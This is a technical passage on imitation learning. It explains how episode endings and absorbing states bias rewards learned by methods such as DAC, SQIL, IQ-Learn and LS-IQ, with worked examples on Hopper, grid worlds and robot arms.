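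The conversion's default reward of 0 does not change the incentives for an agent that trains on the task's own reward. The agent still receives −1 per step until the flag and 0 afterwards, as in the original task with its absorbing state made explicit. An imitation learner, however, computes its own reward from each observation, including the repeated ones. If that reward is a constant c, the learner receives c on all 200 steps, whether or not it reaches the flag. A fixed length removes the bias only if the constant also applies after the original ending.

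A second tool in seals hides the ending and immediately restarts the task, so one episode can contain several attempts, much like the training that Knox and Stone used with human rewards. By default, the tool discards the final observation, but it can keep that observation and add one extra step for the reset.

For a walking robot, the experimenter can also switch off the rule that ends episodes early. Gymnasium's setting for this is "terminate_when_unhealthy". With the rule off, a Hopper that falls stays on the ground, or tries to get up, until the time limit.

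Each of these conversions can change which behaviour is best. Without its ending rule, Hopper may be able to gain reward by dragging itself along the floor, which the rule prevented. If MountainCar restarts whenever the car reaches the flag and each arrival earns a reward, the best policy reaches the flag as often as possible. If the car stays at the flag and collects a reward on every remaining step, the best policy reaches it once, as early as possible. Scores on a converted task are therefore not directly comparable with published scores on the original.

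Converting a task to constant-length episodes also doesn't remove every clue about the reward. According to seals' *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, the toolkit gives Atari games constant-length episodes, but most of the games still show the score on the screen. The package also has a tool that can cover chosen parts of the image.

### Why designers keep early endings

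The imitation library's documentation acknowledges that ending episodes early tends to speed up reinforcement learning, since it removes situations where the agent's actions no longer matter. If an agent early in training falls after 20 steps of a fixed 1,000-step episode, it may spend 98% of the episode on the ground. If episodes ended at each fall, the same 1,000 steps would give it about 50 attempts at staying up.

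*MIMIC-MJX* (2025) trains simulated animals, including a rat, a fruit fly and a stick insect, to reproduce recorded movements. It gives the same reason for ending episodes early. It ends an episode if the animal's position, orientation or joint angles differ too much from the recording, or if the simulation produces invalid numbers. For a mouse's arm fixed at its base, it checks only the joint angles and whether there are invalid numbers.

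These rules contain more information than a rule about falling, because they depend on the demonstration. To survive, a simulated rat has to stay close to the recorded rat. In principle, a constant reward of 1 per step would then be enough to teach imitation to within the permitted error. This is an advantage in a working system, but a researcher testing the system's other rewards would have to account for it.

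Designers still use the sign of the reward on purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026), a method for teaching robots to move from recordings of people, adds a positive constant to the reward at each step. Like Hopper's alive bonus, the constant is meant to discourage early endings and keep the total reward positive.

Ending episodes early is also practical, because a real robot that falls may break, and someone may have to pick it up before it can continue. An engineer who wants a robot that walks has no reason to hide from the learning algorithm that a fall ends the episode. The ending rule becomes a problem when a researcher wants to know how much the robot learned from demonstrations, or which of two algorithms learns more from them.

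The imitation documentation reflects this distinction. The library's default error for episodes of varying length can be overridden with a setting called "allow_variable_horizon", and the documentation gives three situations in which this may be appropriate:

- A researcher wants to study the effect of variable-length episodes, for instance by comparing them with fixed ones.
- A programmer wants to check that an algorithm still runs on such tasks.
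- The ending rule is trivial compared with the behaviour that the agent has to learn.

The documentation's example of the third situation is a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube in a task that ends if the robot falls over. Knowing that it should stay upright helps the robot only a little with the cube, but the documentation still asks researchers to disclose the leak prominently. The library does not apply the check to behavioural cloning or to DAgger, a method in which the expert gives the correct action for states that the agent visits, because both learn from individual decisions and cannot exploit the length of an episode.

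### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Recent imitation papers differ on whether to fix episode length. Chirra and colleagues fixed it for their robot tasks, which they describe as consistent with earlier work. They did not fix it for the simplified arcade games, because doing so made performance significantly worse. Their new reward formula had its clearest advantage on these games, so those results include the effect of anything the agents learned from episode endings.

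*Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) tests its method on Hopper, Walker2d and Humanoid, with 64 expert demonstrations per task. By default, a fall ends the episode in all three. The new method needed about 60,000 steps to reach its best performance on Hopper, compared with about 210,000 for a competing algorithm, and it was also faster on the other two tasks. If that default was in force, part of this gain could come from learning sooner not to fall. A run with a constant reward would help show how large that part is.

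*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) uses the standard Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and HalfCheetah tasks. By default, only HalfCheetah has fixed-length episodes. In the other three, episodes end early if the agent falls, so a positive reward bias would help by encouraging it to stay up. The bias would have no effect on HalfCheetah. A tendency to avoid finishing could not be detected on any of the four tasks.

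LocoMuJoCo's *Source code for loco_mujoco.environments.base* sets another convention for a collection of walking tasks. It limits episodes to 1,000 steps and uses absorbing states by default. These examples are too few to establish what most researchers do, but they show that results from different papers may rest on different treatments of a fall.

### Adding a constant-reward baseline

Researchers could add a check to any imitation experiment, based on the tests by Kostrikov and colleagues and by Jena and colleagues. It takes two more sets of training runs per task, one with a reward of +0.69 on every step and one with −0.69. Learning algorithms can be sensitive to the size of rewards, so it makes sense to use the size that the usual reward formulas give at D = 0.5. The learning algorithm, number of steps and treatment of time limits should also match those of the imitation runs.

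The better of the two results can then serve as the zero point for the imitation scores. Papers often scale scores so that a random agent gets 0 and the expert gets 1. If S is the agent's score, S₀ the better constant-reward score and Sₑ the expert's score, the alternative is

(S − S₀) / (Sₑ − S₀)

If a Hopper agent scores 2,000, the expert 3,000 and a constant-reward agent 1,000, the first agent gets about 0.67 on the usual scale, because a random Hopper agent scores close to zero. On the new scale it gets 0.5. An agent that matches the expert gets 1 on both scales, so the change does not penalise successful imitation. In CartPole, a constant reward can produce the expert's score of 500, so the score cannot be used to measure imitation, and the new formula would divide by zero.

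The constant-reward baseline can underestimate how much an agent gains from episode endings. In DoorKey, an agent given a constant negative reward reached the goal in only 25% of episodes. But the same incentive to end the episode may have helped the agent with a trained discriminator finish once it had found the key, and subtracting 25 percentage points from that agent's success rate would not remove this benefit.

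A second test on a fixed-horizon version of the task covers this gap, since a constant reward there cannot favour any policy. If an agent's score drops sharply on that version, the agent may have relied on when episodes ended, or it may have had less useful experience to learn from, as a robot does when it spends most of its training on the ground. To tell these apart, the researcher can train another agent on the task's true reward in both versions. If that agent's score drops just as much, slower learning is the more likely cause.

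## Does giving the absorbing state its own reward remove the bias?

An agent's preference for long or short episodes depends on the difference between its reward per step and its reward in the absorbing state. Most adversarial imitation programs compute the reward per step from the discriminator but leave the absorbing state's reward at zero. Kostrikov and colleagues proposed computing both from the discriminator, in an algorithm called Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC). Doing so removes the bias in tasks with one kind of ending, if the expert's and the agent's episodes end under the same rules. It works less well when a task can end in either success or failure.

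### How the discriminator scores the end of an episode

DAC adds one number, an indicator, to every state. The indicator is 0 during an episode and 1 in the absorbing state, where all the other numbers are 0. If six numbers describe the robot arm and its block, the program stores seven, and the absorbing state is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1).

The program then processes every episode that ended in a terminal state:

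1. It redirects the last transition to the absorbing state.
2. It appends one transition from the absorbing state to itself. The agent has nothing to do there, so Orsini and colleagues, who built their own version, fill in an action of zero.
3. It includes the appended transition in the discriminator's training data.
4. It converts the discriminator's output for the absorbing state into a reward, with the same formula as for any other step.

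The first two steps apply to both the demonstrations and the agent's own episodes. An episode cut off by a time limit stays unchanged, because the task would have continued.

A demonstration in which the arm touches the block on its third step becomes four transitions, the last of which is an absorbing transition. An untrained arm that misses the block until time runs out produces no absorbing transition. The absorbing state then appears only in the demonstrations, so D is close to 1 there and the reward is high. In Hopper, by contrast, the expert stays up until the time limit while the agent keeps falling, so only the agent reaches the absorbing state, where D is close to 0 and the reward is low.

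The return from the last real step, T, is now

R = r(s_T, a_T) + γr(s_a)/(1 − γ)

where s_a is the absorbing state. The second term, the tail, is the sum of the endless series γr(s_a) + γ²r(s_a) + … At γ = 0.99 it equals 99 times the absorbing state's reward. In an uncorrected program the tail is zero.

Ho and Ermon's method learns only from the agent's latest steps and can need as many as 25 million steps. DAC keeps old steps in a replay buffer and trains both the agent and the discriminator on them, which reduced the number of steps needed by a factor of about 10 on average. A Hopper that has stopped falling produces no new absorbing transitions, but the old ones stay in the buffer and can keep the discriminator's score for falling low.

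### Learning the tail or computing it

A single appended transition can represent an endless stretch of time because it leads from the absorbing state back to itself. Each update moves the estimate V(s_a) towards r(s_a) + γV(s_a), which contains the same estimate. Suppose the reward is 0.69, the estimate starts at 0 and each update moves it all the way to its target. The estimate is 6.6 after 10 updates and 43.9 after 100, and it approaches 69.3 as the updates continue.

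The formula for the tail gives this final value immediately, without repeated updates, but Kostrikov and colleagues found it "much less stable" in practice. They give no reason, but a likely one is that the discriminator keeps changing. If the absorbing state's reward rises by 0.1 between two updates, the formula immediately raises the return of the last real step by 9.9. With repeated updates, the first one raises V(s_a) by only 0.1, so if the reward soon falls again, most of the change never reaches the agent.

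*LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) proved that, for a fixed policy and a fixed reward, the two calculations converge to the same values, so the choice between them affects only how those values are reached. Its method uses the formula successfully, with constant absorbing rewards instead of a discriminator's changing output.

### The three-state task with the absorbing state counted

In the three-state task, the positive reward favoured an agent that went back from s₂ to s₁ once before finishing. Without counting rewards after the goal, its return was 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert.

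We can include the absorbing state by discounting each transition according to when it occurs. At γ = 0.99, the expert's step from s₁ to s₂ has a weight of 1, its step to the goal has 0.99, and the absorbing state has 0.99²/(1 − 0.99), or 98.01. The looping agent takes the first step twice, so that step has a weight of 1 + 0.99² = 1.98. Its step back has 0.99, its step to the goal has 0.97, and the absorbing state has 96.06. Both sets of weights add up to 100 because the task never ends.

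An ideal discriminator again outputs the expert's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. The table also includes the case where, as in DAC, each episode contributes one absorbing transition to the discriminator's data. The expert then has three equally common transitions and the looping agent has five.

| Transition | D, discounted weights | Positive reward | D, one absorbing sample | Positive reward |
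|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ to s₂ | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.455 | 0.606 |
| s₂ back to s₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| s₂ to goal | 0.505 | 0.703 | 0.625 | 0.981 |
| Absorbing state to itself | 0.505 | 0.703 | 0.625 | 0.981 |

With discounted weights, the expert's return is

0.409 + 0.99 × 0.703 + 98.01 × 0.703 = 70.0

and the looping agent's is

1.98 × 0.409 + 0.97 × 0.703 + 96.06 × 0.703 = 69.0

With one absorbing sample per episode, the returns are 97.7 and 96.4. The positive reward now favours the expert in both cases. An agent that looped forever would do far worse, with a return of 20.5 under the first set of rewards and 30.5 under the second.

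The step back still gives a reward of zero, the lowest the formula allows. Before, rewards stopped when the agent reached the goal, so a detour gave it extra steps to collect them. Now the agent also collects rewards after the goal, so the detour only delays them.

With a single sample, the absorbing state makes up a third of the expert's data, instead of 98% under the discounted weights. This does no harm when the two agents match, because the program undercounts the state equally for both and D is 1/2 either way. When they do not match, the discriminator in effect compares how often episodes end. In the earlier example, the driver completes thirty laps before parking and the expert completes three, so the absorbing transition is one of 3,002 for the driver and one of 302 for the expert. D in the absorbing state is then 0.91, and the reward of 2.39 per step adds up to 239 at γ = 0.99. Driving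 forever earns a return of only about 69, so the driver does best by parking.

### Why the sign of the reward stops mattering

An episode that would have ended now continues forever in the absorbing state. Adding a constant to the reward formula therefore changes all returns by the same amount, so the sign of the formula alone can no longer favour long or short episodes. If an experimenter fixes D at 0.5 everywhere, an agent gets 0.69 per step both before and after a fall. A Hopper trained this way should have no reason to stay up, unlike the agents that scored about 1,000 on the same constant reward without the correction.

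Perfect imitation also becomes stable. If the agent behaves exactly like the expert, D is 1/2 on all of the expert's pairs and in the absorbing state, provided the expert's episodes end. Under the positive reward, the return is 69.3, and each step the expert would not take lowers it. Under the negative reward, the return is −69.3, and exiting early no longer improves it because the penalties continue afterwards.

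This cancellation depends on handling time limits correctly. Suppose a program appends the absorbing state after terminations but assigns a value of zero to whatever follows a time-out at 200 steps. With a reward of 0.69 per step, an episode that times out has a return of 60.0, while one that terminates has a return of 69.3. The agent again has a reason to terminate before the time limit, but this time a positive reward causes the minimum-time bias. Bootstrapping at the time limit, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, removes the difference.

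Before the agent matches the expert, the rewards inside and outside the episode usually differ, so the agent still prefers longer or shorter episodes, but the demonstrations now determine which. An untrained Hopper with D = 0.1 on every step gets −2.2 per step under the two-signed reward. Without the correction, its discounted return is −21 if it falls after 10 steps and −139 if it falls after 100, so falling early is better. With the correction, if D is 0.01 in the absorbing state, the reward there is −4.6 per step. The returns become −437 and −308, so staying up longer is better.

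The same formula can therefore produce opposite behaviours. In the two diagnostic tasks by Freire and colleagues, the expert never leaves in EarlyTerm+ and leaves immediately in EarlyTerm−. An ideal discriminator would score the absorbing state low in the first task and high in the second, whichever formula the programmer chose.

A high reward for the absorbing state helps only once the agent has reached that state itself. DAC learns its value estimates from the agent's own transitions and uses the demonstrations only to train the discriminator. An arm that has never touched the block therefore has no absorbing transitions to learn from. It still has to find the block by following the rewards for ordinary steps or by chance.

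### Evidence from robot arms and walking robots

The tasks with the Kuka arm tested whether the correction could overcome a survival bias. The agent moved the arm's gripper and could observe the positions and orientations of the gripper and the three blocks. Kostrikov and colleagues scored the agent only on whether it completed the task.

DAC learned quickly from the same 600 human demonstrations on which the uncorrected positive reward had failed, even though human movements are noisy and sometimes suboptimal. A shortage of data therefore can't explain the failure, and the contrast fits the three-state example well. But the comparison may not isolate the effect of correcting the absorbing state's reward. The paper's algorithm listing for DAC uses the reward that can be positive or negative, so the reward formula may have changed too.

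In a separate experiment, Kostrikov and colleagues kept the two-signed reward and changed only whether the program learned a reward for the absorbing state. They used AIRL's discriminator inside their own training method. They conclude that the two-signed reward also needs a learned reward for the absorbing state.

Orsini and colleagues ran the broadest test, training more than 500,000 agents. For each agent, they randomly chose dozens of settings, such as the learning algorithm, the network size, the reward formula and whether to use DAC's absorbing state. For each choice, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is roughly the best result a researcher could expect from trying 13 random configurations. This makes the comparison less likely to depend on one lucky combination of settings.

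With the absorbing state on, the positive reward lost its advantage on the five tasks with episodes of varying length. The reward that could take either sign now did best on every task with computer-generated demonstrations, and the negative reward did nearly as well. The positive reward did worse on Humanoid and on the task in which a robotic hand turns a pen.

The calculation for the untrained Hopper predicts this pattern. In tasks where the expert never falls, D is low in the absorbing state, so the positive reward there is close to zero. The correction therefore makes little difference with the positive reward, which already encouraged the agent to stay up. Its effect is much larger with the negative and two-signed rewards, because falling used to end the penalties and now leads to an endless series of large ones.

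In all five of these tasks, however, an early ending means failure, so the results cannot show whether the correction also teaches an agent to finish. The evidence for that comes from the Kuka arm and from the two grid worlds in which reaching the goal is the only exit. In those grid worlds, the uncorrected positive reward almost always failed, while Jena and colleagues' version of DAC succeeded in 100% of test episodes in Empty and 83% in DoorKey.

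Al-Hafez and colleagues later reported that the treatment of absorbing states was also useful for Humanoid, where some training runs failed without it.

### When the expert's endings are not the agent's

The correction compares the expert's endings with the agent's, so an ending must mean the same thing for both. Two of the tasks that Orsini and colleagues studied, opening a door and hammering in a nail, show how this can fail. The human demonstrators decided when they had finished, so their recordings vary in length, some running over 200 steps. The agent cannot decide to stop, and each of its episodes lasts exactly 200 steps.

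If a program marks the end of each of these recordings as a termination, the absorbing state becomes typical of the expert but impossible for the agent to reach. No reward for the absorbing state can then help, and the agent may have to compromise in other ways, such as making the same movements at a different speed.

The positive reward did best on these two tasks with human demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because the formulas differ in how heavily they penalise a mismatch that the agent cannot avoid. The Jensen–Shannon divergence behind the positive reward is at most 2 log 2 under their paper's definition, whereas the Kullback–Leibler divergence behind the two-signed reward becomes infinite if the agent visits even one state that the expert never does. They do not draw a general conclusion from only two such tasks.

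Thinning out the demonstrations can create a mismatch even when the expert's and agent's episodes end the same way. Suppose the expert takes 100 steps to reach a goal, and only every 20th step is kept before the absorbing transition is appended. The expert's data then contain five ordinary transitions and one absorbing transition, while an agent that copies the expert perfectly has 100 ordinary transitions and one absorbing transition. An ideal discriminator based only on these proportions gives D = 0.94 in the absorbing state and 0.46 on the ordinary steps. The positive reward is then 2.88 per step after the episode ends and 0.61 per step before, which creates a strong minimum-time bias. Giving the absorbing transition one twentieth of its normal weight in the expert's data would correct the proportions. The Kuka experiments avoided this problem because they used the full recordings.

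An implementation must also record why each episode ended. Suppose a Hopper copies the expert exactly for 20 steps and then falls. If the discriminator receives only those 20 steps, it can rate the agent as a good imitator, because the data doesn't include the fall. The absorbing transition records it. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) adopted DAC's processing of episodes so that the discriminator could distinguish a failure from a time-out.

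Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021), in *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, compared several methods on four simulated walking robots. They left out the absorbing-state indicator because they considered it important mainly for tasks with a goal. To avoid bias, they chose a reward that can be positive or negative, but this reward can still teach an untrained walking robot to fall.

Their results for Hopper are consistent with this problem. Ho and Ermon's method, with the two-signed reward, scored 13 on average, while behavioural cloning scored 1,006 and the demonstrations 1,078. AIRL, which used the same reward with a different discriminator, scored 445. Ho and Ermon's method also scored far below the demonstrations on HalfCheetah, where falling does not end the episode, so the missing absorbing state cannot be its only problem. A run with the indicator switched on would have shown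 how much of the Hopper result came from the bias.

### One absorbing state for several endings

DAC sends every terminated episode to the same absorbing state, whether it ended in success or failure. Jena and colleagues object that if much of the agent's return comes from this state, the agent may settle for any ending that occurs about as often as the expert's.

They tested this in their five grid worlds. The table compares DAC with the two-signed reward without an absorbing-state correction.

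| Task | How an episode can end | DAC | Two-signed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Reaching the goal | 100% | 100% |
| DoorKey | Reaching the goal | 83% | 100% |
| GoToDoor | Opening any of four doors, one of them correct | 26% | 97% |
| RedBlueDoors | Opening the blue door, correct only after the red one | 70% | 91% |
| DistShift | Reaching the goal or touching lava | 76% | 97% |

On GoToDoor, DAC succeeded 26% of the time, close to the quarter expected from always opening the nearest door. This suggests that its agents learned to open a door but not to choose the right one. Even the uncorrected negative reward, with its strong minimum-time bias, succeeded 93% of the time.

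Suppose that the agent stands next to a wrong door and needs five steps to open the red one. The discriminator gives D = 0 for opening the wrong door and D = 1/2 for each step towards the red door and in the absorbing state. Under the positive reward at γ = 0.99, the agent that opens the wrong door gets nothing on the first step and then a discounted total of 68.6 from the absorbing state. Going to the red door gives a return of 69.3. The zero reward for opening the wrong door therefore lowers the return by only 1%, a difference that an agent with slightly inaccurate value estimates could easily miss.

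During training, the wrong door can be the better choice. Suppose the expert needs 10 steps per episode and the agent still needs 43 on average. The absorbing state is four times as common in the expert's data as in the agent's, so D there is 0.8 and the reward is 1.61 per step. The wrong door gives a return of 159.3 and the red door 156.5, because the agent reaches the higher reward four steps sooner through the wrong door.

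If the agent responds by always opening the nearest door, after three steps on average, the absorbing state becomes more common in its data than in the expert's. D for that state falls to 0.27, and the return is 30.7 for the wrong door and 32.9 for the red door. The discriminator has corrected the episode length, and the agent again has a small incentive to choose the correct door. The agent can learn when to finish from the absorbing state's score, but it can learn which door to use only from the steps before the end.

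Jena and colleagues do not specify which reward formula their version of DAC used, but the two-signed reward would not fully solve the problem. If D is 0.8 in the absorbing state and 0.01 for opening the wrong door, with the other values as before, the return is 132.6 for the wrong door and 131.8 for the red door. Without a learned absorbing reward, the returns are −4.6 and 0. The uncorrected two-signed reward may have done so well here because its returns depended only on the last steps, with no large sum of absorbing-state rewards added to both options.

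The experiment is a limited test of DAC itself. The original DAC stores and reuses old experience, whereas Jena and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, which learns only from recent steps. The gap between 26% and 97% is too large to be chance variation between test episodes, but with only three trained agents per task, the 26% could come from one agent that usually succeeded and two that rarely did.

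The DoorKey result suggests another cause of the lower scores. Reaching the goal is the only exit there, so DAC cannot have confused two endings, yet it succeeded in only 83% of test episodes. Jena and colleagues observed that their version learned more slowly, and suspect that learning the absorbing state's reward takes extra time. Unfinished training may also explain some of the shortfall in RedBlueDoors and DistShift. It explains GoToDoor less well, because an agent that had hardly learned anything would be unlikely to come so close to the success rate of choosing a door at random.

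Jena and colleagues make two further complaints, which Wang repeats. The first is that DAC turns a finite task into an endless one. But the usual definition of the return already does this by assigning zero reward after the end, and DAC changes only that reward. The second is that the programmer must modify the task to add an absorbing state, which may be impossible with a real robot or a closed program. However, the algorithm that Kostrikov and colleagues print modifies the recorded episodes, so the task can stay as it is if it reports whether an episode terminated or ran out of time.

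### Separate absorbing states for success and failure

A programmer could keep the learned reward for the steps after an episode ends, but give each kind of ending its own absorbing state. The conversion tool in seals' *Utilities* does something similar by default, repeating the final observation after an episode ends. If that observation shows which door is open, the discriminator can score an open red door and an open blue door differently.

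In the example with the two doors, the red door would keep its return of 69.3. The wrong door would lead to an absorbing state that never occurs in the demonstrations, with D = 0 and a tail of zero. The learned tail, which previously hid the difference between the doors' returns, would now increase it about 100-fold, from 0.69 to 69.3.

The repeated observation helps only if it reveals the outcome. In RedBlueDoors, every episode ends when the blue door opens, so the observation would also need to show whether the red door was already open. If it doesn't, the programmer could replace the indicator with two, one for success and one for failure. The agent would still have to learn from the demonstrations which of the two the expert reaches. Neither Kostrikov and colleagues nor Jena and colleagues tested this, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

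Such labels also give the learner more information about the task, adding to the leak that the imitation library's documentation warns about. With a separate indicator for success, a discriminator could learn from a few demonstrations that the expert's episodes end with that indicator. The learned reward would then be close to the task's own reward for success, and the agent could learn to open the red door without imitating anything else the expert did.

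## How do imitation methods without a discriminator treat endings?

Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC) can learn what an ending is worth because its discriminator scores the absorbing state. Several later imitation methods have no discriminator; some use fixed rewards, and others calculate a reward from a value function or a cloned policy. The programmer has to decide what the time after an ending is worth in these methods, and the usual first choice was again zero.

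### A reward of 1 for the expert and 0 for the agent

The simplest of these methods is soft Q imitation learning (*SQIL*; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019). It puts the demonstrations into the agent's store of past experience with a reward of 1 for every step. As the agent practises, the method adds the agent's own steps with a reward of 0. Every training batch is half demonstrations and half practice. Because the agent learns from stored steps, it can learn that demonstrated states are valuable without reaching them. It also learns to head back towards those states when it strays.

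The store can contain the same state-action pair twice, with a reward of 1 from a demonstration and a reward of 0 from the agent's practice. The value estimate has to fit both, so with equal weights it fits their average. If a pair makes up a share e of the expert's steps and a share p of the agent's, the average reward is e/(e + p). An ideal discriminator would output the same value, D, so SQIL in effect trains the agent on a reward of D without computing it.

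That reward lies between 0 and 1, and SQIL assigns zero value to the time after an episode ends, so in principle SQIL has a survival bias. In the three-state task, the reward D was 1/2 for the step from s₁ to s₂, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a return of 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.67 = 1.16. A path that steps back once before reaching the goal has a higher return of 1.64.

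The learning algorithm adds a second bias toward longer episodes. Soft Q-learning gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choices random, which helps it explore, and the bonus stops when the episode ends. In a state with four equally good actions, the bonus is log 4, or 1.39. An agent that acted at random forever with no other reward would collect 139 at γ = 0.99, more than the 100 it could get from a reward of 1 per step. With continuous actions the effect can reverse, because the bonus is then minus the log of a probability density, which becomes negative when a policy concentrates on a narrow range of actions.

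Reddy and colleagues acknowledge the zero terminal reward but argue that SQIL is not sensitive to it. They tested SQIL on tasks that include walking, where it is always bad for an episode to end, and Lunar Lander, where the episode must end for the agent to succeed. SQIL did well on both. It landed in 88% of episodes, compared with 89% for the expert, so any survival bias was too weak to prevent landing. However, they report no runs with a different terminal reward, so the size of the effect is unknown.

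Their comparisons also show how much a bias can help when it happens to suit the task. They ran Ho and Ermon's method with and without DAC's correction. On Lunar Lander, the uncorrected version used the negative reward, which encourages the craft to end the episode. This bias helped most when the craft started from positions that the demonstrations did not cover. From those positions, the uncorrected version landed in 98% of episodes, SQIL in 89% and the corrected version in 67%. From the usual starting positions, the uncorrected and corrected versions were almost equal, at 95% and 93%.

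In Breakout, the uncorrected version used the positive reward and outperformed SQIL, while the corrected version did worse than SQIL. The player has five lives, and the algorithm received an ending signal after each lost life, so the survival bias could affect learning several times per game.

### Reading a reward off a value function

SQIL fixes the rewards and learns values from them. Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, go the other way. Their method learns a function Q(s,a), the return that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, and works out the reward afterwards. Since Q is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the reward must be

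r = Q(s,a) − γV(s′)

For the robot arm that touches the block on its third step, with γ = 0.9, the three Q-values are 0.81, 0.9 and 1. The first reward is 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0 and the second is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. The third depends on the value of the state after the ending. If that value is 0, the reward for touching the block is 1, which is correct. If it is 10, the value of receiving a reward of 1 per step forever, the third reward is 1 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. Both values give the same return from the last step, because −8 + 0.9 × 10 is also 1. We therefore cannot tell from the Q-values alone how much of the return came before the ending and how much came after it.

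IQ-Learn trains Q so that the rewards it implies are high on the expert's steps and low on the agent's, with a penalty on very large rewards. Q also determines the policy, which chooses each action with probability proportional to e^Q. One function therefore serves as both the discriminator and the value estimate, so the two are no longer trained against each other. For a fixed policy, each Q corresponds to exactly one reward function, so the method can represent every reward that an adversarial method could find.

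The theory again assumes a task that never ends. Al-Hafez and colleagues point out that IQ-Learn multiplies V(s′) by zero when s′ is terminal, as the standard "done" expression does. This would be correct if the absorbing state's reward were known to be zero, but in imitation learning every reward is unknown, so IQ-Learn has the bias that Kostrikov and colleagues found in adversarial methods. ValueDICE, an earlier method that also expresses the reward through Q, must also choose how to treat terminal states.

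The zero doesn't always visibly hurt performance. With a single demonstration per task, Garg and colleagues report scores of 3,546 on Hopper, where the expert scored 3,533, and 5,227 on Humanoid, where the expert scored 5,313. DAC scored 381 on Humanoid in the same comparison. On Hopper, the rewards recovered from Q also had a correlation of 0.99 with the true rewards. But adding a constant to every reward doesn't change a correlation across individual steps, so a recovered reward could correlate perfectly with the true one and still lead the agent to fall.

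The way IQ-Learn estimates the agent's expected return during training may have offset the bias. This return is part of the objective, and IQ-Learn can calculate it in two ways. It can average the implied rewards over the agent's steps, or use a cancellation like the one in potential-based shaping. Along any endless path, the discounted sum of V(s) − γV(s′) reduces to the value of the first state. Garg and colleagues estimate this sum from stored steps of both the agent and the expert, which they found more stable than using only the starting states. According to Al-Hafez and colleagues, this version in effect treats every state the agent visits as a starting state and pushes its value down. States that lead to a fall then also receive a stronger penalty.

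### What is an ending worth at a reward of 2 or −2?

LS-IQ, the method of Al-Hafez and colleagues, keeps the idea of reading a reward off Q and changes the value after an ending. The change depends on a rearrangement of the objective. In a typical setting, the algorithm tries to make r − r²/4 as large as possible on the expert's steps and −r − r²/4 as large as possible on the agent's. Completing the square gives

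r − r²/4 = 1 − (r − 2)²/4

−r − r²/4 = 1 − (r + 2)²/4

The first expression is largest at r = 2 and the second at r = −2. The algorithm therefore fits fixed rewards, as SQIL does, but uses 2 and −2 instead of 1 and 0. Al-Hafez and colleagues call these values r_max and r_min. The size of these values would change with a different penalty on large rewards.

A pair that both the expert and the agent visit gets the average reward, 4D − 2. This is 2 for a step that only the expert takes, −2 for one that only the agent takes, and 0 for one that both take equally often. Like the two-signed reward, it averages below zero on the agent's steps until imitation is perfect, but it never falls below −2. With a value of zero after the ending, it therefore creates a minimum-time bias early in training, whereas SQIL's reward creates a survival bias. In an endless task, changing the rewards from 1 and 0 to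 2 and −2 would matter only because it changes their scale.

Suppose an untrained robot takes only steps that the expert would not take, and γ is 0.99. If the value after a fall is zero, falling now gives a return of −2. Staying up for another 50 steps gives about −79, so the robot does better by falling.

Since the rewards are fixed, the value of the absorbing state is known in advance to be r_A/(1 − γ), where r_A is 2 if the ending occurs in a demonstration and −2 if it occurs in the agent's own experience. At γ = 0.99, these values are 200 and −200. A fall then gives a return of −2 + 0.99 × (−200) = −200, the same as staying up forever without imitating the expert. Any step that resembles the expert's raises the return above −200, so the robot no longer gains by falling early.

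The bonus for random choices would push the values outside the range −200 to 200, so Al-Hafez and colleagues leave it out of the calculation and estimate it separately. They also clip the targets for Q to this range, which stops errors in the network from growing without limit.

The method assigns the value of 200 or −200 to the step that ends the episode, rather than to a single absorbing state shared by all endings. In the room with four doors, only the agent opens wrong doors, so opening one would be worth −200. If the agent opened the red door as often as the expert, the targets of 200 and −200 would average to 0. The method could therefore separate success from failure without extra indicators, which DAC struggled to do in the experiments of Jena and colleagues. Al-Hafez and colleagues did not test it on such a task, and the endings they describe are failures.

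### Point masses, humanoids and a walking Atlas

In the smallest test, a point starts in one of four squares and must reach a green area in the middle. Entering a red area ends the episode. The expert always takes the shortest path and never touches the red area, so the agent has to learn from its own failures that entering it is bad. With IQ-Learn's zero, the agent did not reach the goal consistently, because a value of about −2 is too weak a signal. The agent solved the task with the corrected value.

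The most informative experiment uses Humanoid and compares three versions of LS-IQ. The version with the corrected value and clipped targets learned the task, and its estimate for steps that ended in a fall went to −200, as the theory predicts. The second version kept the clipping but set the value after a fall to zero. Its estimates for those steps stayed between −2 and −6, and some of its training runs failed. In the failed runs, the average value of ordinary steps was close to or below that of steps that led to a fall, so the agent had little or no reason to stay up. These value estimates connect the failure to the bias more directly than a low score does.

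The third version had neither the correction nor the clipping. Its value estimates exploded, and its scores varied widely between runs, though some runs still did reasonably well.

The evidence from Walker2d, Hopper and Atlas is weaker. Atlas, a simulated humanoid robot, has to walk at the expert's speed of 1.25 m/s. IQ-Learn without the cancellation did poorly on all three tasks, where episodes are more likely to end early than in Ant and HalfCheetah. Al-Hafez and colleagues suggest that IQ-Learn did not penalise falls enough on Walker2d and Hopper. LS-IQ did better, but it also differs from IQ-Learn in other ways, including the clipping. When Al-Hafez and colleagues later isolated the treatment of endings, they chose Humanoid because Walker2d and Hopper were too easy for the effect to show. This makes it less likely that the zero alone explains IQ-Learn's poor results on those two tasks.

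### A shortcut that may bring the survival bias back

The final version of LS-IQ also changes the target for Q on the expert's steps, which improved its results considerably. The algorithm sets this target directly to 200, the value of receiving 2 forever, instead of using the reward plus the value of the next state. This gives every demonstration a fixed scale, even if the recording stops at a time limit. Al-Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that this change introduces a bias towards the expert's data and is not strictly equivalent to the original objective.

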